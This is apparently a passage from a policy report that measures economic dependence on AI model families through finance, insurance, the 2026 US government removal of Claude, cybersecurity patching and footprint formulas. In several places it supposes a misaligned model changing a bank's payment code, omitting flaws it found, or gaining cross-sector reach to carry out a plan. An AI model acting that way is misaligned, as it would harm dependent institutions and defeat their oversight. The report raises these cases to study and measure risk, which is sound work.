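The three criteria capture information that market share omits. Suppose a country has 100 banks. Supplier X serves 60 of them, but only 3 use it for a critical function, and each could replace it in a day. Supplier Y serves 15, of which 12 use it for critical functions and would need 60 days to replace it. X has four times as many customers as Y, but multiplying critical users by replacement days gives 3 bank-days of exposure for X and 720 for Y. This formula is only an illustration, and it treats every critical function as equally important, but it shows how losing the most popular model could do far less harm than losing another.

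For the real families, only the first criterion has public numbers, such as those from the Cambridge survey. No public survey divides critical functions by family. Firms use nearly three developers on average, which is mildly reassuring about ease of replacement, but a bank with a second contract may not have tested the second model on the same work.

EU supervisors may be able to measure this reliance better. DORA counts indirect reliance, so a bank that uses Claude through Amazon should in principle count as relying on Anthropic as well as Amazon. If the contract registers consistently recorded the model behind each service, supervisors could calculate how many European banks depend on each model family, and for what. In finance, this would solve the problem of the civil servant's letter, where the parties that know what a model is used for don't know which model it is.

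Even complete registers would capture only part of the risk from a misaligned system. Both regimes focus on harm from supplier failure, but a misaligned model could cause harm while the service runs normally. Its opportunities to do so would depend on its permissions, which none of the three criteria measures directly. A model that a bank could replace in an hour would score as a minor dependency, yet it might have authority to change the bank's payment code during that hour. Easy replacement does help once somebody notices the problem.

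### Why one widely used model is hard to insure

Insurers use these models and also insure other companies that do. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

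Insurers call this problem accumulation, and a simple calculation shows why it worries them. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI error. The expected cost is

10,000 × 0.1% × $1 million = $10 million a year

If the errors are independent, about ten policyholders claim in a typical year, and more than 20 claim in only about one year in 600. The insurer can charge each policyholder a little over $1,000 and be fairly sure of covering its costs.

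Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and a fault in it causes all their losses at once. The chance is still 0.1% a year and the expected annual cost is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the other it owes $10 billion, equal to a thousand years of those premiums. If half the customers used a second, unrelated model with the same chance of failing, the insurer would instead face a $5 billion loss in about one year out of 500. Its average cost wouldn't change, but it would need much less money in reserve to survive a bad year.

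Insurers cover hurricanes, which also produce many claims at once, but they have long records of past storms and can limit how many houses they insure on one coast. They have no such record for faults in a model family, and the affected customers could be anywhere. The closest equivalent to counting houses on a coast is estimating how many of their policyholders depend on the same family.

Insurers also need to know a model family's footprint across sectors. In the invented economy, the bank, the ministry's software vendor and the grid operator all depend on Family A. An insurer that covers all three might think its risks were well spread because these customers are in different industries. It could ask them which models they use, but the software vendor buys its summaries by the page and may not know.

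## Government and infrastructure

Governments seldom publish how much of their work uses each model family. An unusual amount of detail is available for the United States. In February 2026 its president ordered every federal agency to stop using one family, Claude, and the lawsuits that followed made contracts, emails and removal orders public.

### Four ways in

Central purchasing is the most visible way Claude enters government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, announced an agreement with Anthropic to supply Claude to all three branches of government, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month earlier, the Pentagon's AI office had given the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Such deals are weak evidence of how much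 agencies use Claude, since $200 million is a maximum and an agency can hold licences that its staff never use.

The government also has to approve a model's security before it can be used for sensitive work. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security ratings for unclassified data. A model family that already has these approvals has a head start over any replacement, even a better one.

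The Pentagon also runs its own platform, GenAI.mil, which it opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model family on it. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, and that the dispute with Anthropic ended plans to add Claude. User counts from before that date therefore cover only Gemini.

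| Date | Users of GenAI.mil | Families available |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Gemini |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1.5 million | Gemini |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Gemini |
| One week in September 2026 | More than 2 million | Gemini, GPT, Grok |

The first two figures come from Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, the third from Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and the last from Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reports only that 1.5 million people use the platform, which is the safer reading. On either reading, about two-thirds of the people with access used it in that September week.

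Most of this appears to be office work. The Pentagon expects its version of ChatGPT to help with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous official complained of having no API access, no way to build agents and no AI in the email inbox. Some users do seem able to build agents, since the platform's task force was teaching sailors to do so in July. Still, the model probably acts on users' behalf much less than the figure of two million users suggests.

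Claude became more embedded in the military through contractors' software. Defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, and an April 2026 order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes its use in connection with various military operations. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. One was the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence.

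Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying solely on one model had been a mistake. He presumably meant the classified systems, because GenAI.mil, the main unclassified platform, ran on Gemini. If so, for part of 2026 the Pentagon used one model family for nearly all its classified work and another for everything on GenAI.mil. People on each network would then have had only one family to choose from, even though the Pentagon as a whole had more than one supplier.

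Staff also use models they pay for themselves. The official who complained about GenAI.mil has a personal Claude subscription and said 20 minutes with it at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. Much of that difference probably comes from the agents and connections the official lacks at work rather than from Claude itself. Counts of government contracts or platform users would not include this use.

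### An order to remove one family

The dispute grew out of the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

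On February 27 President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The civilian agencies' responses show part of Claude's footprint in government. GSA removed Claude from USAi, a service it offers to other agencies. The Departments of State, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services began cutting off Claude, as did the Office of Personnel Management, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and NASA. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's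 models. This list of twelve civilian bodies doesn't show how many people at each one used Claude or how much work they gave it.

At least one department didn't know how much it relied on the model. On March 2, three days after the president told it to stop using the model, Health and Human Services instructed employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

Most civilian agencies acted within days, and the Treasury had removed all Anthropic models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon took about seven months. On March 5 its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. On September 10 Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and said that Palantir's had moved months before. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using the products,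 according to the South Korean news site iNews24. iNews24 attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

The contrast probably reflects how deeply the model was built into each system. An agency can block a chatbot at its firewall in an afternoon, but replacing a model inside a contractor's classified product means rebuilding part of the product and testing the new model. The seven months don't measure that difficulty alone, because the order allowed six. Michael's 90% is a spoken estimate and could refer to systems, users or requests.

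How well the replacements work is harder to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Both men had reasons to play down any problems, since Michael had argued for the change and Palantir wanted to keep its customer.

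The order also affected companies outside the defense sector. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product". Code that Claude wrote stays in a product after an agency turns off access to the model, and a contractor may not know which parts Claude wrote.

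### Who controls a model after delivery

In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's case, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, leaving the department with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, press reports in the case identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

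Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had any remote control over its models. After delivering a model, Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the weights or shut the model down. Its restrictions were only contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't intervene.

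These facts weaken the case that Anthropic could sabotage an operation remotely, but they are less reassuring if the model itself is misaligned. The developer can't monitor the model on a classified network, so the customer has to detect any misbehaviour. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The models that replaced it therefore pose a similar problem, and their developers couldn't monitor them on an equally closed network either.

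The appeals court in Washington pointed to a less direct form of control, Anthropic's ability to shape Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The majority wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A military customer that wants the best models has to keep accepting new weights. It can test each version first, but the new version usually gets the old one's permissions, as in coding agents.

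The two courts reached opposite results under two different laws.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was a refused contract term |
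| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that days before Hegseth called the company a threat, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to treat it as essential to national security. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin's ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

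The appeals court majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, because under the 2018 law even a well-intentioned supplier can pose a risk by manipulating a product so that it refuses some functions. The judges took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon. He argues that a company can decline the government's business, but can't become embedded in military systems and still keep a private veto over lawful operations.

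Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. That would make it harder for any developer to limit what its models may do in military work, even if it thought them too unreliable for a task.

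On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists it as ongoing in November. For now Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but civilian agencies may use it. After preliminary rulings in the spring, MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. If such a contractor said in a survey that it uses Claude, the answer would be true of only some of its projects.

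The US government has also limited what other developers can do. In June, a presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on without prior government approval, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). This addresses the fear that a supplier could switch off a model during a battle. But a developer might also need approval to correct a dangerous fault in its own model, and any delay would leave the faulty model running.

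### Project Glasswing

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get a newer model from the same family. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted access to the model and briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use it. It then extended access to government partners and gave national security customers free help securing critical software.

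By mid-April, news reports indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies follow. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services about six weeks earlier. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting a Claude model while the Pentagon's leadership called Anthropic a security risk. Lin treated this cooperation as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The government also ordered Anthropic to suspend two models that month.

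Mythos's findings also created work in the private sector. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Bank of America disclosed in October that it had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. A measure based on tokens or spending would include the searches for flaws but not the patching that followed.

A model that only searches for flaws may have a small acting footprint, because people decide what to do with the results. Its position is still sensitive, because each unpatched flaw in a bank's software is a possible way in, and the model finds it before the bank knows about it. A misaligned model could also leave some flaws off the list, as a misaligned code reviewer could. But copies of the model don't share a memory, so a copy at one bank normally can't use flaws found at another.

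### Advising an operator or controlling equipment

"AI in infrastructure" can mean different things. At a hypothetical grid operator, a model might explain a fault code to an engineer, write a maintenance program, or send the command that opens a circuit breaker. An engineer can question the explanation, and colleagues can test the program before using it, but the command takes effect at once and could cut off a town's electricity.

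Project Glasswing helps people find weaknesses in the software behind essential services. Using Mythos for this doesn't require giving it control of equipment such as turbines or water pumps, but a bad repair can still disrupt those services if it makes a control system fail.

Regulators can bar a model family before anyone considers giving it control of infrastructure. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, rejected a request to authorise a Claude model and called its use "strictly prohibited". The request concerned the regulator's own approval of the model, so it isn't evidence that a power plant used Claude or that Claude operated a reactor.

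The Pentagon dispute is more directly about physical control. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, while the Pentagon wanted no contractual limit on lawful uses. The court record documents a disagreement over permitted uses, but it doesn't establish that Claude ever controlled a weapon by itself. Sorting intelligence in Maven is a different task, though it can also have physical consequences if commanders act on the analysis. Having a person make the final decision therefore reduces the model's power without removing it.

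### The November 2026 outages

In mid-November 2026 a series of failures grounded flights across the United States, stopped emails and interrupted bank transactions. People quickly suspected AI. On November 17 *Fortune* ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI".

Officials found no coordinated cyberattack. The government and the affected companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft, whose office services had failed, said AI hadn't caused its outage.

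AI played an indirect part in some of the failures. Advanced models were finding software flaws so quickly that technical teams rushed to patch them before attackers could exploit them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the failure of an internal NSA communications system and to the banking outages. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. According to the Associated Press, the director of national intelligence also attributed the NSA failure to patching.

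Specialists disagreed about the disruption. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called it a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees the model's recommendation but not the other systems the patch could affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered it a necessary stage. He compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is a nuisance but much better than a collapse. In both accounts, people remain responsible for installing the patches, though the speed of the models' discoveries put them under pressure.

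If patches caused the banking failures, several organisations failed in similar ways without necessarily running the same model in their payment systems. They may only have been responding to the same kind of warning at the same time. A model family can affect organisations outside its footprint, since a firm with no Anthropic contract could still have to install an urgent repair for a flaw that Mythos had found. The public explanations don't identify which models found the flaws behind the failed patches, so it would be wrong to blame the outages on the Claude family.

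A register of the models and software that essential services depend on would have helped investigators check for a common cause, because they could have compared the failed systems' suppliers and recent patches within hours. Without one, outsiders can go days without knowing whether the failures came from a shared model or coincided by chance, even when officials are right that there was no attack.

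## Combining the sectors into one estimate

The evidence from software, finance, government and infrastructure comes in units as different as pull requests and weekly users, and nobody adds it up. A simple formula shows what an economy-wide total would require. For one model family,

footprint = sum over all sectors of w × a × q

- w is the sector's weight, or how much it counts in the total. The weights add up to 1.
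- a is the share of the sector's work done with any AI model.
- q is the family's share of that AI work.

Total adoption is the sum of w × a across sectors. The acting footprint is the sum of w × a × g, where g is the share of the family's work in a sector that is done without a person approving each step.

In the invented economy of a bank, a ministry and a grid operator, AI does 700 of the bank's 1,000 daily tasks, so a = 0.70. Family A does 300 of those 700, so q = 0.43, and 80 of its 300 tasks need no approval, so g = 0.27. Multiplying a by q gives Family A's 30% share of the bank's work.

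Here is a second invented example, with four sectors that count equally.

| Sector | w | a | q | g | Footprint | Acting footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 6.25% | 1.9% |
| Finance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Government | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Infrastructure | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Total | 1 | | | | 9.0% | 2.1% |

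Total adoption is about 21%. Software supplies 69% of the footprint and 89% of the acting footprint because it has the highest a, q and g, which the formula multiplies together. Infrastructure has the same weight as software but less than one three-hundredth of software's acting footprint.

The term q has to be a share of AI work, not an average over firms. Suppose two banks are the same size. One does 50% of its work with AI, all of it with Claude, and the other does 10% with AI, none of it with Claude. Claude does 25% of their combined work. Averaging the banks' Claude shares (100% and 0%) would set q at 50%, and multiplying that by the 30% of their combined work done with AI would give only 15%. This mistake is easy to make because most surveys ask about firms.

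### Ranges for Claude and GPT

The real numbers are much less certain. The table gives a low and a high value for each term, with a middle value in brackets. Many of these values are guesses.

| | Software | Finance | Government | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20–0.60 (0.35) | 0.05–0.30 (0.15) | 0.02–0.20 (0.08) | 0.01–0.10 (0.04) |
| q, Claude | 0.45–0.75 (0.60) | 0.15–0.55 (0.35) | 0–0.30 (0.10) | 0.15–0.55 (0.35) |
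| q, GPT | 0.15–0.40 (0.25) | 0.30–0.55 (0.40) | 0.10–0.50 (0.30) | 0.30–0.55 (0.40) |
| g, both | 0.10–0.60 (0.30) | 0.01–0.20 (0.05) | 0–0.10 (0.02) | 0–0.05 (0.01) |

In the software row, the range for *a* starts near 18%, the share of public pull requests that carried an agent's mark in late November. The upper end allows for private and unmarked code, which nobody has counted. Claude's share of software work is about 45% if it earns a proportional part of the spending on coding tools, and about 75% if measured by marked pull requests.

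In finance, the low values of q come from the Cambridge survey, where OpenAI received about 29% of all mentions of a model developer and Anthropic about 13%. The high values are Menlo's estimate for Anthropic and a16z's for OpenAI, both of which cover business spending in general. The technology chiefs a16z surveyed expected little change in 2026, projecting shares of 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. There is no infrastructure survey that names model families, so we use the finance ranges for that sector too.

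The government values are rough judgements based on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude and the late arrival of GPT on its main platform. The values of g are the weakest, because code review figures show only whether somebody looked at the finished change, and an agent may have taken forty unapproved steps before that.

With equal weights, the formula gives these results.

| | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
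| Footprint, all terms low | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Footprint, all terms in the middle | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Footprint, all terms high | 18% | 14% |
| Acting footprint, all terms low | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Acting footprint, all terms in the middle | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Acting footprint, all terms high | 7.8% | 4.7% |

The extremes are unlikely, since every term would have to be wrong in the same direction. The two families also can't both reach their high values in finance unless some tasks pass through both. Even so, the highest estimate of Claude's acting footprint is more than thirty times the lowest, compared with about seven times for its footprint.

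To find the term that matters most, one can change a single term from low to high and keep the rest in the middle.

| Term changed | Claude footprint | GPT footprint | Claude acting | GPT acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in software | 4.9–10.9% | 3.8–6.3% | 1.0–2.8% | 0.5–1.2% |
| q in software | 5.8–8.4% | 3.8–6.0% | 1.3–2.0% | 0.5–1.1% |
| a in finance | 6.2–8.4% | 3.7–6.2% | 1.6–1.7% | 0.7–0.8% |
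| g in software | no change | no change | 0.6–3.2% | 0.3–1.4% |

The biggest uncertainty in Claude's footprint is how much software work uses AI at all. For GPT, uncertainty about the use of AI in finance matters just as much. The biggest uncertainty in both models' acting footprints is how often coding agents work without approval. Vendors' market shares get most of the attention and have the best data, but they add less uncertainty than these factors, so even a perfect market survey would narrow the estimates only modestly.

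### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are convenient but have no other justification. Weighting by employment would give government far more weight than software, because government employs many more people. Weighting by criticality would increase the weight on infrastructure. The next table applies invented weights of each kind to the middle values.

| Weights for software, finance, government, infrastructure | Claude | GPT |
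|---|---|---|
| Equal: 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Closer to employment: 5%, 15%, 70%, 10% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Closer to criticality: 10%, 30%, 20%, 40% | 4.4% | 3.8% |

Claude leads by half under the first set of weights but trails under the second, even though the facts are the same. An estimate of a family's footprint therefore means little unless its author also publishes the weights.

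Economic output seems like a more neutral choice, and Hulten's theorem gives a reason to use it. Under the theorem, a small productivity shock to one industry changes total output by the size of the shock times the industry's sales relative to GDP. If electricity sales equal 2% of GDP, a 1% fall in the electricity industry's productivity lowers GDP by about 0.02%.

The rule works badly for large shocks. Losing all electricity would reduce output by far more than 2%, because almost nothing else could run. *Hall-Like Transversal Stress and Sandpile Criticality on Real Production Networks* (2026) notes in its literature review that later researchers have extended the analysis beyond Hulten's theorem to cases like this. Akimitsu makes a similar point about the materials used to make AI chips. They account for so little of a product's cost that a higher price barely matters, but losing the supply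 can stop production.

Output weights suit questions about everyday effects, such as the economic loss from a slightly worse model. Criticality weights suit questions about what a misaligned system could damage, but choosing them requires judgement.

### Counting the same work twice

The sectors also overlap. If "software" means all programming and "finance" means everything banks do, a bank's programmers belong to both, and so does the code Claude writes for them. An estimate has to define all sectors by industry or all of them by type of work. The software evidence mostly describes a type of work, while the finance surveys describe an industry, so the ranges above probably count some bank code twice.

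Products that serve several sectors cause a similar problem. Three firms handle the civil servant's letter before it reaches Family A. If each reported the same 1,000 requests, a researcher who added the reports would get 3,000. The cleanest rule is to count each request once, in the sector of the organisation that uses the answer.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) expect double counting to have a negligible effect on user counts. A vendor that sends requests for 50,000 people adds only one extra user to the total. That reasoning doesn't apply to tokens or spending, because the vendor's figure would include all the usage of those 50,000 people.

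According to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a16z found that much of large companies' AI use runs through Microsoft, whose 365 Copilot leads in workplace chat. Because Copilot has used GPT models, adding Microsoft's figure to OpenAI's can count the same work twice. It can also credit GPT with work that Copilot sends to other model families.

### Is access to every sector worth more than the sum?

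The formula counts 1% of all work the same whichever sector it is in. With equal weights, a family that did 36% of the work in software and none in the other three sectors would have a footprint of 9%, the same as a family that did 9% of the work in each of the four sectors. If a misaligned system needed access to every sector to carry out a plan, it could not do so through the first family alone.

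The geometric mean captures this requirement. It multiplies the four sectors' a × q values and takes the fourth root of the product, so a zero in any sector makes the whole measure zero. The second family still scores 9% and the first scores 0. For the real families, the middle values give

Claude: (0.21 × 0.0525 × 0.008 × 0.014)^(1/4) = 3.3%

GPT: (0.0875 × 0.06 × 0.024 × 0.016)^(1/4) = 3.8%

GPT is slightly ahead of Claude on breadth, mainly because Claude has so little of the assumed government work. The difference is far too small to trust, but ranking the two families by breadth clearly gives a different result from ranking them by volume.

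Cen and colleagues' map of the AI supply chain provides a rough check. They grouped organisations that share many partners, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own group. For relationships involving AI models, OpenAI had 213 such partners, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. The groups are not economic sectors, and Google's figure covers more than Gemini, but OpenAI reaches more widely than Anthropic by this measure too.

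The better measure depends on what the system would have to do. If control of one sector were enough to cause a disaster, the family's largest sector would matter most, and both the sum and the geometric mean would mislead. Combined access could matter more than the sum indicates if a family wrote the grid operator's software and also ran the program that reads its fault codes. But every added sector also brings more people who might notice a problem, and a discovery at one bank could lead customers everywhere to shut the model off. No published data show which effect is larger.

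### How shocks spread between sectors

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) examines a related question for ordinary suppliers and shows why a problem in one industry may not average out across the economy. According to Akimitsu's summary, when industries buy from one another, shocks to individual suppliers can move total output, and the structure of the network determines how far those shocks spread.

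Their model gives each sector an influence, which can replace the weight w in the footprint formula. With n sectors,

influence of a sector = α/n + (1 − α) × sum over its customers of (share of the customer's inputs it supplies × the customer's influence)

where α is the share of labour in production. A sector is influential if it supplies influential customers. The influences add up to 1.

Suppose there are four sectors, α is 0.5, and every sector, including infrastructure itself, buys all its inputs from infrastructure. Infrastructure then has an influence of 0.5/4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625, and each other sector has 0.125. With these weights, the family in the first table has a footprint of 5% instead of 9%, because it does little work in infrastructure. If software supplied every sector instead, the footprint would be 17%.

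Real networks are less extreme, but some sectors have effects far beyond their size. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) gives the example of the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which first hit electricity generation and then quickly caused substantial losses in other industries. A study of natural disasters that Akimitsu cites found that customers suffered most when they couldn't easily replace what the damaged supplier made, so the time needed to switch models matters here as well.

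These models only partly fit a fault in a model family, because they usually trace an independent shock from one sector along the supply links. A fault in Claude's weights could appear in a bank and a ministry at the same time, even if neither buys anything from the other. As with the insurer's policyholders, a shared cause removes the benefit of spreading risk. If four equal, unconnected sectors each typically swing by 10%, total output varies by about 5% when the swings are independent and by the full 10% when they coincide.

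*Risk in Network Economies* (2022) argues on mathematical grounds that economists should allow for correlated shocks, because assuming that shocks are independent conflicts with almost all observed networks. A widely shared model would be another reason to allow for them.

### The EU's test of reach

European law already includes a measure of reach. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model that has an equivalent impact.

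One of those criteria is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The EU AI Act presumes this when a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching that number doesn't classify the model automatically, because the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria and decide.

| | EU reach presumption | Footprint |
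|---|---|---|
| Unit | Registered business users | Share of work |
| Object | One model | A whole family |
| Amount of use | Ignored | Counted |
| Sector | Ignored | Counted through the weights |
| Permissions | Ignored | Counted in the acting footprint |

The presumption would cover a model that 12,000 hairdressers use for appointment reminders but not one that runs switching equipment for 40 grid operators. The threshold of 10,000 is also low for the leading families. Among the American businesses in Ramp's data alone, about 38,000 pay Anthropic and about 35,000 pay OpenAI. These figures don't count EU users of a single model, but they suggest that the threshold would do little to distinguish one popular family from another.

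The wider list partly makes up for this by including the number of end users and, among the tests of capability, a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can also update the criteria without a new law (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*), so it could add the sectors where customers use a model.

Röttger and colleagues propose a more precise test based on how many people use a model directly. Everyone who makes a model available to many users, including cloud companies and software vendors, would report monthly how many people sent it more than a set number of requests. The authority would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys because people often don't know which model they use, and they reject downloads and online mentions as too distant from actual use. Their scheme could work better than a survey for the civil servant, because the vendor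 of her records program would have to report its users and therefore find out which model the program uses.

They exclude use in critical settings such as infrastructure and finance, and judge that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. They are concerned about bias, such as a popular chatbot nudging millions of people towards one political view. Their judgement about catastrophe is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but harder to apply to agents that can change payment code. A count of users would not distinguish the two.

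### What developers would have to publish

Most of the guesses in the estimate concern facts that somebody already has or could easily record.

| Missing number | Disclosure that would supply it | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share of tasks done with AI, by sector | Employers, through official surveys |
| q | Requests by customer's sector, in a common unit | Developers and cloud resellers |
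| g | Actions taken with and without approval, by sector | Agent vendors and their customers |
| Use inside other products | The model behind each AI feature | Software vendors and subcontractors |
| The family's boundary | Parent models, and teachers used for distillation | Developers |

A single developer's figures aren't enough to calculate q. If Anthropic reported that 10% of Claude's work was for banks, outsiders still wouldn't know what share of banks' AI work Claude does. They would also need figures from OpenAI, Google and other developers, in the same unit.

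Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, recommends in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that developers share their usage by geography, sector and use case. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found significant progress among the leading developers and less among the others. It concluded that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists the 13 developers the transparency report covered, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

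*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter assessment and gives less reason for optimism. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions. Answers to several of them would directly help estimate a footprint, such as how much people use a model, how its use divides between consumers and businesses, and which five companies and five government contracts are the largest. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and usage and impact were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall reflects harder questions, since only nine stayed the same. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

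Information about which models belong to the family is no better. Google and OpenAI scored zero on the index's questions about the model itself, including one about which models it derives from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also finds gaps in model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside open models. The cards often omit whether a model was trained partly on another model's answers, so users can't tell what they depend on indirectly.

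Estimates based on customer spending also omit developers' own use of their models, such as the work that Claude does inside Anthropic or GPT does inside OpenAI, because no customer pays for it. This work might include writing code for the next model, possibly with broader permissions than any bank would allow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose how they use models internally, along with the models' capabilities, safeguards and governance. It covers disclosure to regulators as well as to the public, since some of this information could be too sensitive to publish.

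## What happens when a model is withdrawn

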